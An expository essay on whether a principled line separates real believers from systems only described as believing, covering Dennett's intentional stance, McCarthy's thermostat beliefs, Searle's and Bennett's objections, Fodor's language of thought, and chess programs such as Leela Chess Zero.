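# Real and As-If Belief: Is There a Line Between Systems That Believe and Desire and Systems Only Described That Way?

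## The question and the theory that says it needs no sharp answer

People explain one another's actions by what they believe and want. A woman takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Her belief is how she takes the world to be, her desire is how she is disposed to make it, and explaining her action requires both. People also talk this way about dogs, wasps, thermostats, chess programs and language models (the systems behind chatbots). Some of this talk seems literal, but some is plainly a manner of speaking. Someone who says the lift wants to go to the basement is making an as-if ascription, because they do not hold that the lift really wants anything. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a principled boundary separates real believers from as-if ones.

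Beliefs and desires are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. (The word here has nothing to do with doing things on purpose.) Boulders and trees are not about anything, so there seems to be a gulf between matter and mind, as Philip Johnson-Laird wrote in *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books. Someone may also believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although Twain and Clemens were the same man. Swapping the names can therefore make a true sentence about a belief false, though it leaves "Twain smoked cigars" true. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett used this failure of substitution as a working mark of intentional language.

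His larger purpose was to ask what a thing must be like for us to describe it successfully in terms of beliefs and desires. His answer grew into intentional systems theory, which holds that to have beliefs and desires is to be predictable in a certain way, with no hidden fact behind the predictions. Dennett (1981) defended the theory more fully in *True Believers*, and he summarised it in *Intentional Systems Theory*, an essay for McLaughlin, Beckermann and Walter's *Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind* (2009).

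### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he calls stances, and an alarm clock can illustrate all three. Someone taking the physical stance finds out what the clock is made of and what state its parts are in, then applies the laws of physics. This always works in principle, but nobody does it to learn when a clock will ring, because there are far too many details. People keep the physical stance for breakdowns and odd circumstances, such as Dennett's example of a clock pumped full of liquid helium, where knowing what clocks are for doesn't help.

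From the design stance, we predict what a thing will do without considering what it is made of. If the alarm hand on a clock points at seven, we predict that the clock will ring at seven, whether it contains springs, batteries or silicon chips. This requires the extra assumption that the thing is an alarm clock and works as alarm clocks should, which is false if the clock is broken.

The intentional stance treats the clock as a rational agent that wants to wake its owner at seven, believes that seven has come, and therefore rings. This prediction is correct but unnecessary, because the design stance already gives it, and Dennett concedes in the Handbook essay that an alarm clock is too simple to need such treatment. By 1971, Dennett reported, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance, and a human opponent did better to work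 out the most rational move and expect the program to make it. This strategy assumes that the designers designed the program well and that it works as designed.

The strategy is to treat the thing as a rational agent first, then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want on the same basis. We then predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. Dennett's example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and cheese at another on the right. The mouse ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and it ought to want to get the cheese and avoid the cat. We can therefore predict that it will go right, without ever having run mice through mazes.

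The theory depends mostly on what a system "ought" to believe and desire, and in *True Believers* Dennett gives rules for both. We ascribe to the system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. A person in a crowded room could work out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers but has no interest in it, so we don't ascribe a belief about it. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few others, then add desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to these. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, which consists mainly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he is sitting in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise that assumption downward as we find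 mistakes.

This procedure is circular because it identifies beliefs and desires by reference to each other. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and the evidence for that desire depends on what else he believes. Dennett accepted this circularity in 1971 and based the attributions on the creature's needs, the regularities of its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

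An intentional system is anything whose behaviour one can usefully and voluminously predict from the intentional stance. The adverbs exclude a lectern, because we can predict that it will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to. The predictions need not be precise. The stance is no good for predicting a stock trader's exact purchases, but it is quite good for predicting that the trader will not buy utilities today. Dennett makes the bold claim that every system that meets this definition is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

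### Where real believing would stop

If Dennett is right, some unexpected things count as believers. He says the strategy works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time, so one can use it to design better traps for them. He also applies it to birds, fish, reptiles, insects, spiders, chess computers and, more modestly, thermostats. Clams, in his description, will not relax their grip until they are convinced that the danger has passed. For places with late spring storms, he recommends apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. He also recalls an electrician who, explaining how to protect a water pump, said that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path.

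He calls this collection of cases motley and allows that it may contain outright frauds. He declines to take the obvious next step of separating the systems that really have beliefs from those that are merely handy to treat as if they did. That would be "a Sisyphean labor", he writes, unless somebody ended it by fiat.

In the Handbook essay, Dennett asks where real believing and desiring stop and the as-if kind begins as we move down from people to mindless things. He rejects the demand for a bright line, meaning a sharp, principled boundary between real and as-if believers. He supports this with a graded series of examples, from natural selection and the cuckoo chick to Sherlock Holmes.

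Biologists say that natural selection favours one design over another for a reason, such as better camouflage, although no thinker has that reason in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes its hosts' eggs out of the nest. There is an excellent reason for this, since the chick will then get all the food, but hardly anyone supposes that the chick understands it. Sherlock Holmes, by contrast, understands his reasons and can explain them to Watson. We can explain each case in the same way, by showing that what was done made sense given certain ends and circumstances.

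Dennett proposes that clear human belief is the limiting case of this common pattern, as a circle is the limiting case of an ellipse. An ellipse grows rounder as its two foci move together, and when they meet it is a circle, though nothing new has been added. On his view the human case grows out of the others, whereas on the more familiar view human belief is the original and talk about what chicks and clocks believe is a metaphor drawn from it.

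A graded series cannot prove this on its own, because the same words might fit natural selection and Holmes for quite different reasons. A defender of the bright line will reply that Holmes acts on his reasons, whereas the cuckoo chick does not act on the reason for its behavior, which only explains why there are cuckoos that behave like that. So Dennett needs an argument that nothing new appears at any step up the series. His main argument, in *True Believers*, is that if we enrich a thermostat by small additions, there is "no magic moment" at which it begins to represent the world.

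### What "no bright line" can mean

The claim that there is no bright line can mean very different things. In its mildest form, it means that the boundary is vague but the ends are clear, as with baldness. No number of hairs divides the bald from the rest, but a man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not. The doubtful cases don't show that nobody is really bald, or that everybody is a little bald. Belief could be similar, with people clearly in, stones clearly out and wasps somewhere in between. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper that examines whether artificial systems could have beliefs and desires, interprets the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account as allowing such cases. On this account, even a system without consciousness could be a borderline believer if it had the right dispositions of behaviour and thought.

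A stronger claim is that there is no difference in kind, so simple systems have a very small amount of what people have in abundance. Heat illustrates this claim better than baldness does. "Hot" is as vague as "bald", but an ice cube does contain thermal energy, only less than a kettle of boiling water, whereas a man with a full head of hair does not have a small amount of baldness. If belief is like thermal energy, as-if belief is not a separate category. Vagueness alone does not establish this claim. Dennett asserts it outright about people and thermostats. He says they differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding the inside of the simple system gives very little help with the complex one.

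So his critics can accept that the line between real and as-if belief is blurry, as long as the difference is principled and has clear cases on either side. Borderline cases would not undermine that difference, just as they do not undermine the difference between being bald and not being bald.

The most radical claim is that the answer depends on the interpreter's interests, so the same thing may be a believer for one observer and not for another. A discussion on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety forum, takes this view of whether a system "is" an agent, under the heading *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*. A commenter there grants that the intentional stance explains the human concept of agency, but asks why its predictions succeed. Their success in every situation seen so far gives no assurance about new ones. This objection has force against any theory that stops at the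 success of the predictions, and Dennett half concedes it. He thinks it is true but strikingly uninformative to say that evolution designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to, and he could not say how the machinery manages it.

### The charge of instrumentalism

Many readers took Dennett to hold the interpreter-relative view, or else to be an instrumentalist, who treats beliefs as fictions useful for prediction. They had some reason to, because he wrote in his first paper that a thing is an intentional system only relative to the strategy of someone trying to predict its behavior. He thought doubts about whether the chess computer really has beliefs were misplaced, because his definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires". The calculation would come out the same whether the ascribed items were called beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional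 whatnots". He considered the choice of stance pragmatic, not right or wrong in itself.

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett took much of this back. He admitted that he had sometimes invited the observer-relative reading and said he wanted to discourage it. He suggested that it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

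The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a hard case for the theory. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement particle by particle, without needing to think of anyone as wanting anything, and asked whether humans would still count as believers from the Martians' standpoint. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. They could foresee the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but they might not see that indefinitely many other motions, by indefinitely many other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That regularity exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and Dennett later made such "real patterns" central to the theory.

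The reply is a good answer to the idea that belief is in the eye of the beholder, but some relativity remains. Two rival interpretations of a person may work about equally well. When people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, although Dennett adds that when and why there is no such fact is itself an objective matter. He calls the position a milder sort of realism. On this later view, the thermostat and its owner do not differ in kind, and that is a fact about them that does not depend on any observer's interests.

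Dennett is still called an instrumentalist, although he has denied being one. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981), Stephen Stich wanted to strip the notion of an intentional system of its instrumentalism and its idealised rationality, and *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) describes Dennett's attitude as operationalistic or instrumentalistic. Dennett is partly to blame, because even in *True Believers* he calls his criterion "apparently shallow and instrumentalistic" before arguing that it severely constrains what a genuine believer can be like inside.

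### The rival positions

Dennett's theory is a form of interpretivism, which holds that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that fit it and, on wider versions, to think and feel in such ways too. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor require inner states that carry the belief's content. Eliminativists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland hold that nothing has beliefs, including people. John Searle would draw the line at original intentionality, which a state has independently of how anyone uses it. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, stays closer to Dennett but adds a unity condition, which requires talk of beliefs and desires to group together behaviour that no simpler mechanical description groups.

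Others make consciousness the test, at least for desire. On the hedonic theory, wanting something is fundamentally a matter of pleasure, so a system that could feel nothing would want nothing. *AI Wellbeing* offers the counterexample of an agent that acts from duty, as Immanuel Kant thought a moral agent should, and takes no pleasure in it. Such an agent seems conceivable, and it seems to want to do its duty.

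## The lectern and the thermostat: is there a bottom to the scale?

If a system has beliefs whenever its behaviour can be predicted by treating it as a rational agent, it is not obvious that anything lacks beliefs. Dennett raised this difficulty himself in *True Believers*, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern is fully rational, believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to remain there. We would predict that it will stay put, and it does. If this success makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one, and we learn nothing about people by calling them believers.

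### Ruling out the lectern

Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the stance gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we picked its beliefs and desires to suit. If somebody pushed it across the room, an agent that wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world would try to get back, but the lectern doesn't. We could save our account of its beliefs and desires by adding that it now takes its new position for the centre, but then no behaviour could count against that account. A thermostat, by contrast, turns the heating on if somebody opens a window in winter.

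Dennett's answer seems to depend on who is predicting, since Nozick's Martians would gain no predictive power from taking the stance even toward people. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern, and he supports this with an imaginary contest. A Martian and an Earthling overhear a Mrs Gardner on the telephone and learn that her caller will be home within the hour, with the boss, and will pick up some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only by calculating every movement along the route, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away, and the Earthling's success without those calculations looks like magic to him.

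A later critique, *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, replies that a rolling rock would baffle this Martian just as much. The Earthling sees that nothing on the slope could stop the rock and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down, while the Martian has to simulate every bounce. Being predictable without knowledge of the details is therefore not a sign of belief, since rocks are predictable in this way too. The critique also argues that the theory is circular, because Dennett defines the stance as treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, and then explains having beliefs as being predictable from the stance.

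Mark Richard (1994), in *What Isn't a Belief?*, argued that Dennett had not solved the lectern problem, and that someone who cannot say what isn't a belief cannot say what is one either. As Dennett understood him, Richard took the defence to be about laws. We can drop laws about what lecterns want because they have physical equivalents that predict just as well, while laws about what people want supposedly have none. That defence would be fragile, because a long enough list of physical conditions could match any law about people too. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, granted that such a list exists but thought it unimportant. Somebody could in principle write an equally long physical list for "is a herbivore", and herbivores would be no less real.

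His own answer relied on the number of successful predictions. No single success counts for much, and we can make only one prediction about the lectern, that it will do nothing. With people, we can make as many predictions as we like, on the spot, and most of them will do far better than chance. We make them by working out what a rational person would do, rather than by learning a law for each case. If we know that a woman wants to stay dry and believes that rain is coming, we can say what she will probably do if her umbrella is missing or a friend offers her a lift.

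This rules out the lectern and the rock, since saying what the rock wants predicts little except that it will end up at the bottom. *Agents and Devices* (2018) adds that someone who says a falling stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's physics explains directly. But the number of predictions is a matter of degree, and Dennett doesn't say how many are enough. The thermostat allows only a handful. *Agents and Devices* treats it as a borderline case, because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as an agent.

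### Three beliefs for a thermostat

Searle, in *Can Computers Think?*, recalls asking the computer scientist John McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy's published answer, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), distinguishes whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. It is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to thermostats was legitimate but unnecessary, and admitted that he did it partly as a provocation. For complicated programs, he thought it useful even to someone who has the complete code, because a simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations will yield a general statement about what the program does.

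McCarthy stated his criteria for a good ascription of belief using a function B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s counts as believing the sentence p. The sentences are in the language of whoever is describing the machine, and the machine need not contain them. The criteria apply to B as a whole. Under a good B, the machine should believe the more obvious consequences of its beliefs, and those beliefs should be as consistent as possible. New beliefs should follow from old ones or come in as observations or messages. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions account equally well for its behaviour and its changes of state, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

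If we prefer to ascribe fewer beliefs, we should ascribe none to a stone. A stone doesn't change or behave, so ascribing beliefs to it would explain nothing more. The same reasoning applies to the lectern, and it is cleaner than Dennett's because it doesn't depend on what an observer already knew.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on at a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. It doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of that phrase is part of our language. McCarthy finds that this ascription meets his conditions, although the thermostat does no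 reasoning. He says the gain is modest, but one advantage he finds is that the pattern of three beliefs and a goal stays much the same across thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms.

His own heating system is a more convincing example. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither did; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. Talking about beliefs helped him list the possible faults, but a plumber with a diagram of the pipes and wires could have made the same list.

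The thermostat counts as having beliefs because McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs applies only to choices between ascriptions of beliefs. Ascribing three beliefs to the thermostat accounts for its behaviour better than ascribing none, and the preference doesn't require us to compare that ascription with an explanation that mentions only a sensor and a switch.

### Searle's counterexample

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejected McCarthy's claim. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so if a theory implies otherwise, that is a counterexample to the theory. He admitted asserting this "without argument".

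A counterexample refutes a theory only if we are surer of the example than of the theory, and Dennett and McCarthy reject Searle's example. Science does sometimes overturn a classification that everyone took for granted, but zoologists could point to lungs and milk when they stopped counting whales as fish. Anyone who counts thermostats as believers needs evidence of similar weight, and the modest convenience of describing a heating system that way is not enough. Searle's assertion is therefore only a starting point, but a reasonable one that puts the burden of proof on the other side.

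Searle also argues that real beliefs have conditions under which they are true, and that they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. A thermostat has nothing like a nervous belief, but it arguably has something like a truth condition, since its "too cold" state is right when the room is cold and wrong when the room is warm but someone has left an ice pack on the sensor. If a believer had to be capable of everything on Searle's list, dogs would probably fail too, although he thinks it natural to credit them with mental states.

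Searle also complained that if thermostats believe, "the mind is everywhere", and nobody could use the theory to explain how minds differ from livers or light switches. McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant that all machinery believes. Telephones and light switches don't qualify, because ascribing beliefs that meet his conditions is never the best way to express what someone knows about them. He had already remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats but harder to credit with beliefs. Thermostats sometimes do qualify, as when a child hears that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. She learns what will happen to the furnace through concepts she already has.

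That answers the charge that McCarthy put minds everywhere, but the candle example doesn't show that the thermostat literally thinks. The child would learn just as much if "fool" and "thinking" were metaphors. Searle holds that they are, because tools serve our purposes and we naturally lend them our own intentionality. He also insists that understanding can come in degrees even though some things have none at all. He says he understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all, while his car and his adding machine understand nothing because "they are not in that line of business".

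### Adding to the thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett tries to show that the scale has no zero point separating us from the thermostat. He begins by granting the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including whether the boiler is on and what to do if it wants the room warmer. McCarthy had allowed it only three and had specifically denied it an opinion about whether the heat is on. So even in about the simplest possible case, two sympathetic interpreters listed different beliefs, and it is hard to see what fact about the thermostat could show that one of them was wrong.

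Dennett then concedes that half a dozen beliefs is too many, since a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it "believes" that some A is too F or too G, and that if it "wants" A to be more F it should do K. The letters are blanks because the same mechanism, with a different sensor and output, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal change.

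He next adds to the thermostat piece by piece. It gets an eye to detect when the people in the room are huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It gets enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Its tasks now include choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. These additions require a great deal of new internal machinery. Each belief-like state also has a larger role, because the system can now derive it from other states and use it as a premise in further reasoning.

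As more is added to the system, fewer interpretations of the blanks remain possible. We can no longer unhook it and use it to control a train, because its eye, its geographical information and its dealings with fuel merchants would make no sense there. If somebody moved it to new surroundings, it would register the change and adjust. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle, and we say that the system has beliefs about heat and about this very room. Even then, which room those beliefs are about depends partly on where the system is. Dennett thinks the same is true of people. A man's belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in his own cellar, rather than an identical one on a distant duplicate of Earth, because of where he is.

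It is hard to say which addition first gave the system beliefs. The eye may be the best candidate, because a system with two ways of checking whether the room is cold can detect when they disagree, so the candle might no longer fool it. But an eye can be better or worse at recognising shivering, and the system can give its evidence more or less weight, so this addition could be made in smaller steps. Dennett concludes that there was no magic moment when the system began to believe.

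This doesn't show that the thermostat had a little belief at the start, any more than the lack of a decisive hair shows that everyone is a little bald. Dennett reaches that further conclusion by saying that the simple thermostat already has "a minimally demanding representation of the world". But his additions steadily narrow the range of surroundings in which the system will work. A doorstop is undemanding in the same way, since it will work under almost any door, and nobody supposes that it has a vague belief about doors. Dennett could answer that a doorstop is not an intentional system, and that only something that regulates an intentional system's behaviour can be a representation. But then the thermostat has a representation only if it was already an intentional system, which Searle and others dispute.

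Searle thinks that giving the thermostat an eye and a fuel budget would achieve nothing. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. Searle then puts the man inside a robot, where some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the limbs. The man still understands nothing, because he has no idea where the symbols come from or what they do. The example is persuasive about the man, but Dennett ascribes beliefs to the whole system, and it is a further claim that the robot understands nothing because the man inside it doesn't.

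McCarthy made the opposite objection in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before the essay appeared in print. He thought Dennett's standard for ascribing beliefs was too strict. He put the thermostat at level 1 of intentionality, or perhaps level 2, and compared calling it intentional to admitting 1 or 2 to the number system. He suspected that Dennett demanded unnecessarily complete sets of beliefs and desires to win over behaviourists, who distrusted all such talk, and he compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense. McCarthy doubted that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals, and guessed that much less complete sets would be reasonable. His 1979 paper has a possible example, a trip-planning program that might have to treat books as having a passive form of knowledge.

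When McCarthy answered Searle a few months later, he used the numbers 0 and 1 instead. He wrote that we don't need a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but we include 0 and 1 in it anyway. This is a good reason for a theorist to begin with thermostats, since formal theories often run more smoothly with the trivial cases included, but it is a poor reason to think that thermostats believe things. Mathematicians count zero as a number without supposing that an empty set has members. McCarthy might not have objected much to this, because he held that words like "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories. On that view, people who use such a word beyond the range of its theory have to improvise, and there may be no settled answer about whether a thermostat has beliefs.

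### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett sides with Dennett but wants to exclude thermostats from the systems that have beliefs, and unlike Searle he gives a reason. He holds that we are entitled to talk of beliefs and desires only where it brings together behaviour that a chemical account would leave unconnected. Such talk seems to need a justification because chemical explanations of an animal's movements go deeper and can be more precise. One might instead say that we talk of beliefs only as a stopgap, because we don't know the chemistry. One might also say that no justification is needed, because we are free to look at things however we like. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, hopes that nobody really believes this about "people and thermostats and vending machines and lecterns".

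He illustrates this with two imaginary animals. The first lives in water, and whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. That description already covers all the relevant behaviour, so adding that the animal wants food and thinks waving will get it some doesn't unify any more of its behaviour.

The other animal gets food in many ways. It responds to various smells and sounds, and it runs, swims, climbs or kills as the occasion requires. The only thing these occasions have in common is that the animal can do something that will get it food. Its movements are alike only in that they do get it food. If we describe the occasions and movements without mentioning food, we have only a miscellaneous list. That is why Bennett thinks we may say that this animal wants food and thinks that what it is doing will get it.

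Real animals make mistakes, so he loosens the description to include occasions that are, given the animal's senses, significantly similar to those on which food really is available. The animal must then move in a way that would probably bring it food if food were available. An animal that snaps at a piece of bark shaped like a fly can still fit this description.

The grouping must also support predictions. Suppose the animal can now reach food only by digging, and nobody has ever seen it dig. We have reason to expect digging if we assume that it wants food and will do what gets food, but not if we have only a list of its past responses. Bennett gives two possible reasons to trust this prediction. Natural selection may have given the animal its mechanisms because they get food, in which case there may well be others that we haven't seen. Or the animal may learn from experience what gets it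 food, and may have learned about digging when nobody was watching.

The plain thermostat belongs with the tentacle-waver, because everything it does can be described without mentioning beliefs. It closes a switch when its sensor falls below the setting. McCarthy points out that thermostats work by different mechanisms, but this description fits all of them. Bennett allows that the thermostat has the bare skeleton of intentionality, because it does one thing as a way to bring about another. An ordinary vending machine lacks even that, because nothing it does gets coins into it. Bennett thinks even a semblance of belief requires a goal, so he could not accept McCarthy's suggestion of belief without goals.

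Dennett's improved thermostat does much better on the unity condition. Its inputs include shivering people, a spoken complaint and a December date in Winnipeg, which share no sensory feature and are alike only in bearing on whether the room is cold. Its actions include buying fuel and checking the weather stripping, which are alike only in helping to keep the room warm. The unity condition therefore gives a rough answer to the question of where belief begins, though Dennett saw no magic moment. Belief begins somewhere among the additions to the thermostat, as it becomes impossible to cover the system's behaviour with one simple mechanical description.

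The answer is rough because behaviour can be more or less varied, and Bennett accepts that talk of beliefs can therefore be more or less justified. But he points out that such a scale can have a bottom, and that some things may lie below it. In *Thoughtful Brutes*, he makes the related point that tall men differ from short ones only in degree, "but there are tall men".

He also thinks that Dennett is committed to something like the unity condition. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, credits Dennett with the rule that a claim about an animal's beliefs must stand up to lower-level "killjoy" explanations, some of which don't involve intentionality. Dennett has written elsewhere that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation disconfirms the intentional one. If that is right about animals, it is hard to see why it should not apply to thermostats, which have a simple mechanical explanation.

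Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that there are no genuinely goal-directed systems of the kind Bennett wants to separate from the rest. A perfect one would respond appropriately, and on principle, to every new circumstance. No person or animal manages that, so we find only better and worse approximations, just as real bearings only approximate frictionless ones. Some engineers are dull and habit-bound and others are brilliant, and Dennett asks how adroit a system would have to be to count as real. One theorist will see a unifying concept where another sees "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", that is, for a list of automatic responses. Dennett thinks Bennett partly concedes this by asking when we may expect the list to have more items than we have observed.

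This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a sharp line partway up the scale. When an animal has a dozen food-getting routines, one biologist may reasonably speak of what it wants while another goes on listing routines. But Bennett never asked for perfect rationality, and the tentacle-waver has only one routine, so "wants" would not be short for a list. Dennett's reply doesn't explain why such a creature is on the scale. He says only that we can always give up intentional talk in favour of mechanism and may keep it where we find it illuminating. That makes the matter depend on our interests, which Bennett had hoped to avoid. The bottom of Bennett's scale is also blurred, though. "The sensor is below the setting" already covers countless different arrangements of molecules, so where the scale ends depends on how much variety we are willing to count as a single kind of input.

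## The chess computer: must a belief be written down inside?

A thermostat is so simple that nobody needs to mention its beliefs. Chess programs are more complicated, and people who play against them mostly do what Dennett's theory recommends. They rank the legal moves from best to worst and expect the program to play the best one.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives a position in which this works well. White can move a knight to g6, where Black must take it with a pawn. A white rook can then give checkmate on h4, and no other first move wins. Anyone who sees this will expect a strong program to give up the knight, and Leela Chess Zero does. Leela is the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network. Nobody wrote rules for its style of play; training adjusted the numbers inside the network until it played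 well.

We could get the same prediction from the program itself only by doing its arithmetic. The network that proposes Leela's moves has about 109 million adjustable numbers, and no line of its code is about sacrificing knights. The intentional stance also gives the same prediction for any other strong program, however it works, but someone who had traced Leela's arithmetic would have to start again.

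The intentional stance can fail to predict the program's moves in several ways. Its predictions depend on assumptions about the program's goals and information, which may include information about its opponent, such as Dennett's example of his own weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. If several moves are equally good, the stance gives no way to predict which one the program will make. If the program is much stronger than its opponent, he cannot predict its moves because he cannot find the best ones himself, although he can predict that he will lose.

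A program may also play badly. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela had failed, so anyone who expected that version to give up the knight would have been wrong. A person who worked through the program's arithmetic would have foreseen the mistake, but someone relying on the intentional stance would have had no warning of it. Dennett called predictions made from the stance precarious, and thought programmers' success could be measured by whether enough of them came true to be useful.

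### Fodor's sentences in the head

Fodor agreed that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour very well. He thought the natural explanation was that beliefs are real states inside the believer, a view he called Intentional Realism and defended in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, reports that such states must be capable of being true or false and must be among the causes of what the believer does. If a woman believes that there is milk in the fridge, some state of her brain means that there is milk in the fridge and helps cause her to go there.

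Fodor also argued that these states form a language of thought, with parts that combine as words do in a sentence. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This would be a strange coincidence if the two thoughts were unrelated states, but we should expect it if both consist of the same three symbols in a different order. The theory also explains how a mere mechanism can reason. A computer can rearrange symbols according to their shapes, without understanding them, so that true premises lead to true conclusions.

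If Fodor is right, we have a principled reason to deny that the thermostat has beliefs. Its "too cold" state switches on the boiler and is arguably right or wrong about the room, but the state has no parts that the thermostat could rearrange into a different belief.

Dennett's best-known counterexample comes from *A Cure for the Common Code*, his review of an earlier book by Fodor. A chess programmer had complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit came from how the rest of the program worked. A program might develop such a habit if, for example, it scored positions by the number of squares its pieces attacked, since a queen in the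 open attacks many.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that a system must represent what its computations operate on, but need not represent the rules it follows. The chess program computes over board positions, so it must represent those. But it never consults a rule about queens, so the thought that the queen should come out early never occurs in it. This reply is consistent, but under Fodor's criterion some of the beliefs we attribute to a single system can be real and others as-if, so the criterion does not sort systems into believers and non-believers. The program may really represent where its queen is while only behaving as if it believed in bringing the queen out early.

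The same happens with people, as in Dennett's example of a driver who swerves to avoid an accident. To explain this, we have to suppose he believed that the thing in front of him was solid, that turning the wheel would turn the car, that the road to one side was clear and firm, and so on indefinitely. Nobody has found these beliefs written down in a driver's brain. A defender of Fodor can say that the brain stores a few beliefs and works out the others on demand. Most people, for example, have never considered whether giraffes wear hats but can answer at once. But the driver had no time to work anything out, and his belief that the road was firm still guided him. So either he didn't really believe it, or some beliefs are more like the program's belief about its queen than like sentences.

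The example shows that we ascribe many beliefs without caring whether there is an inner sentence for each, though the driver may still have some inner sentences. If we refuse to credit the chess program with its belief about queens, we must also refuse to credit the driver with a great many beliefs.

Dennett also argues that inner sentences are not enough for belief. In *Get Real*, he discusses CYC, Douglas Lenat's project to write down millions of propositions by hand and connect them to a program that draws inferences from them. If believing were just a matter of storing the right sentences, CYC ought to be an excellent believer. Dennett reports that most cognitive scientists considered it a brave attempt at an impossible project, and he doubts that many would accept a theory of which sentences are stored in such a system as a theory of belief. In 1971 he made a similar point about a sheikh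 who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheikh possesses the information in a sense, but not in the sense that matters for what he does.

CYC is a good objection to the view that storing a sentence is enough for belief, but Fodor did not hold that view. According to Dennett's review, he accepted that a state is a belief only if it has the right connections to perception, action and other mental states, and CYC had no senses and nothing it needed to do. Fodor denied only that these connections settle what the belief is about, which he thought depends mainly on what causes the symbol. He was prepared to accept that a creature could have the thought that three is a prime number and no other mental states.

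Fodor and Dennett really do disagree here, and chess programs are a good test. Fodor thinks a symbol in a program could still mean "rook" even if the program knows about nothing except chess. Dennett thinks a state's meaning depends on what the rest of the system can do with it, so a state in a machine that can only play chess means correspondingly less. In 1971 he called the rationality of such a machine "pinched and artificial".

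### How much structure belief requires

Dennett still thinks that what is inside a system matters. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Dennett (1995) agreed with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust or jello could not have beliefs. "There has to be structure", he wrote, meaning parts that can change state and so change what the agent believes.

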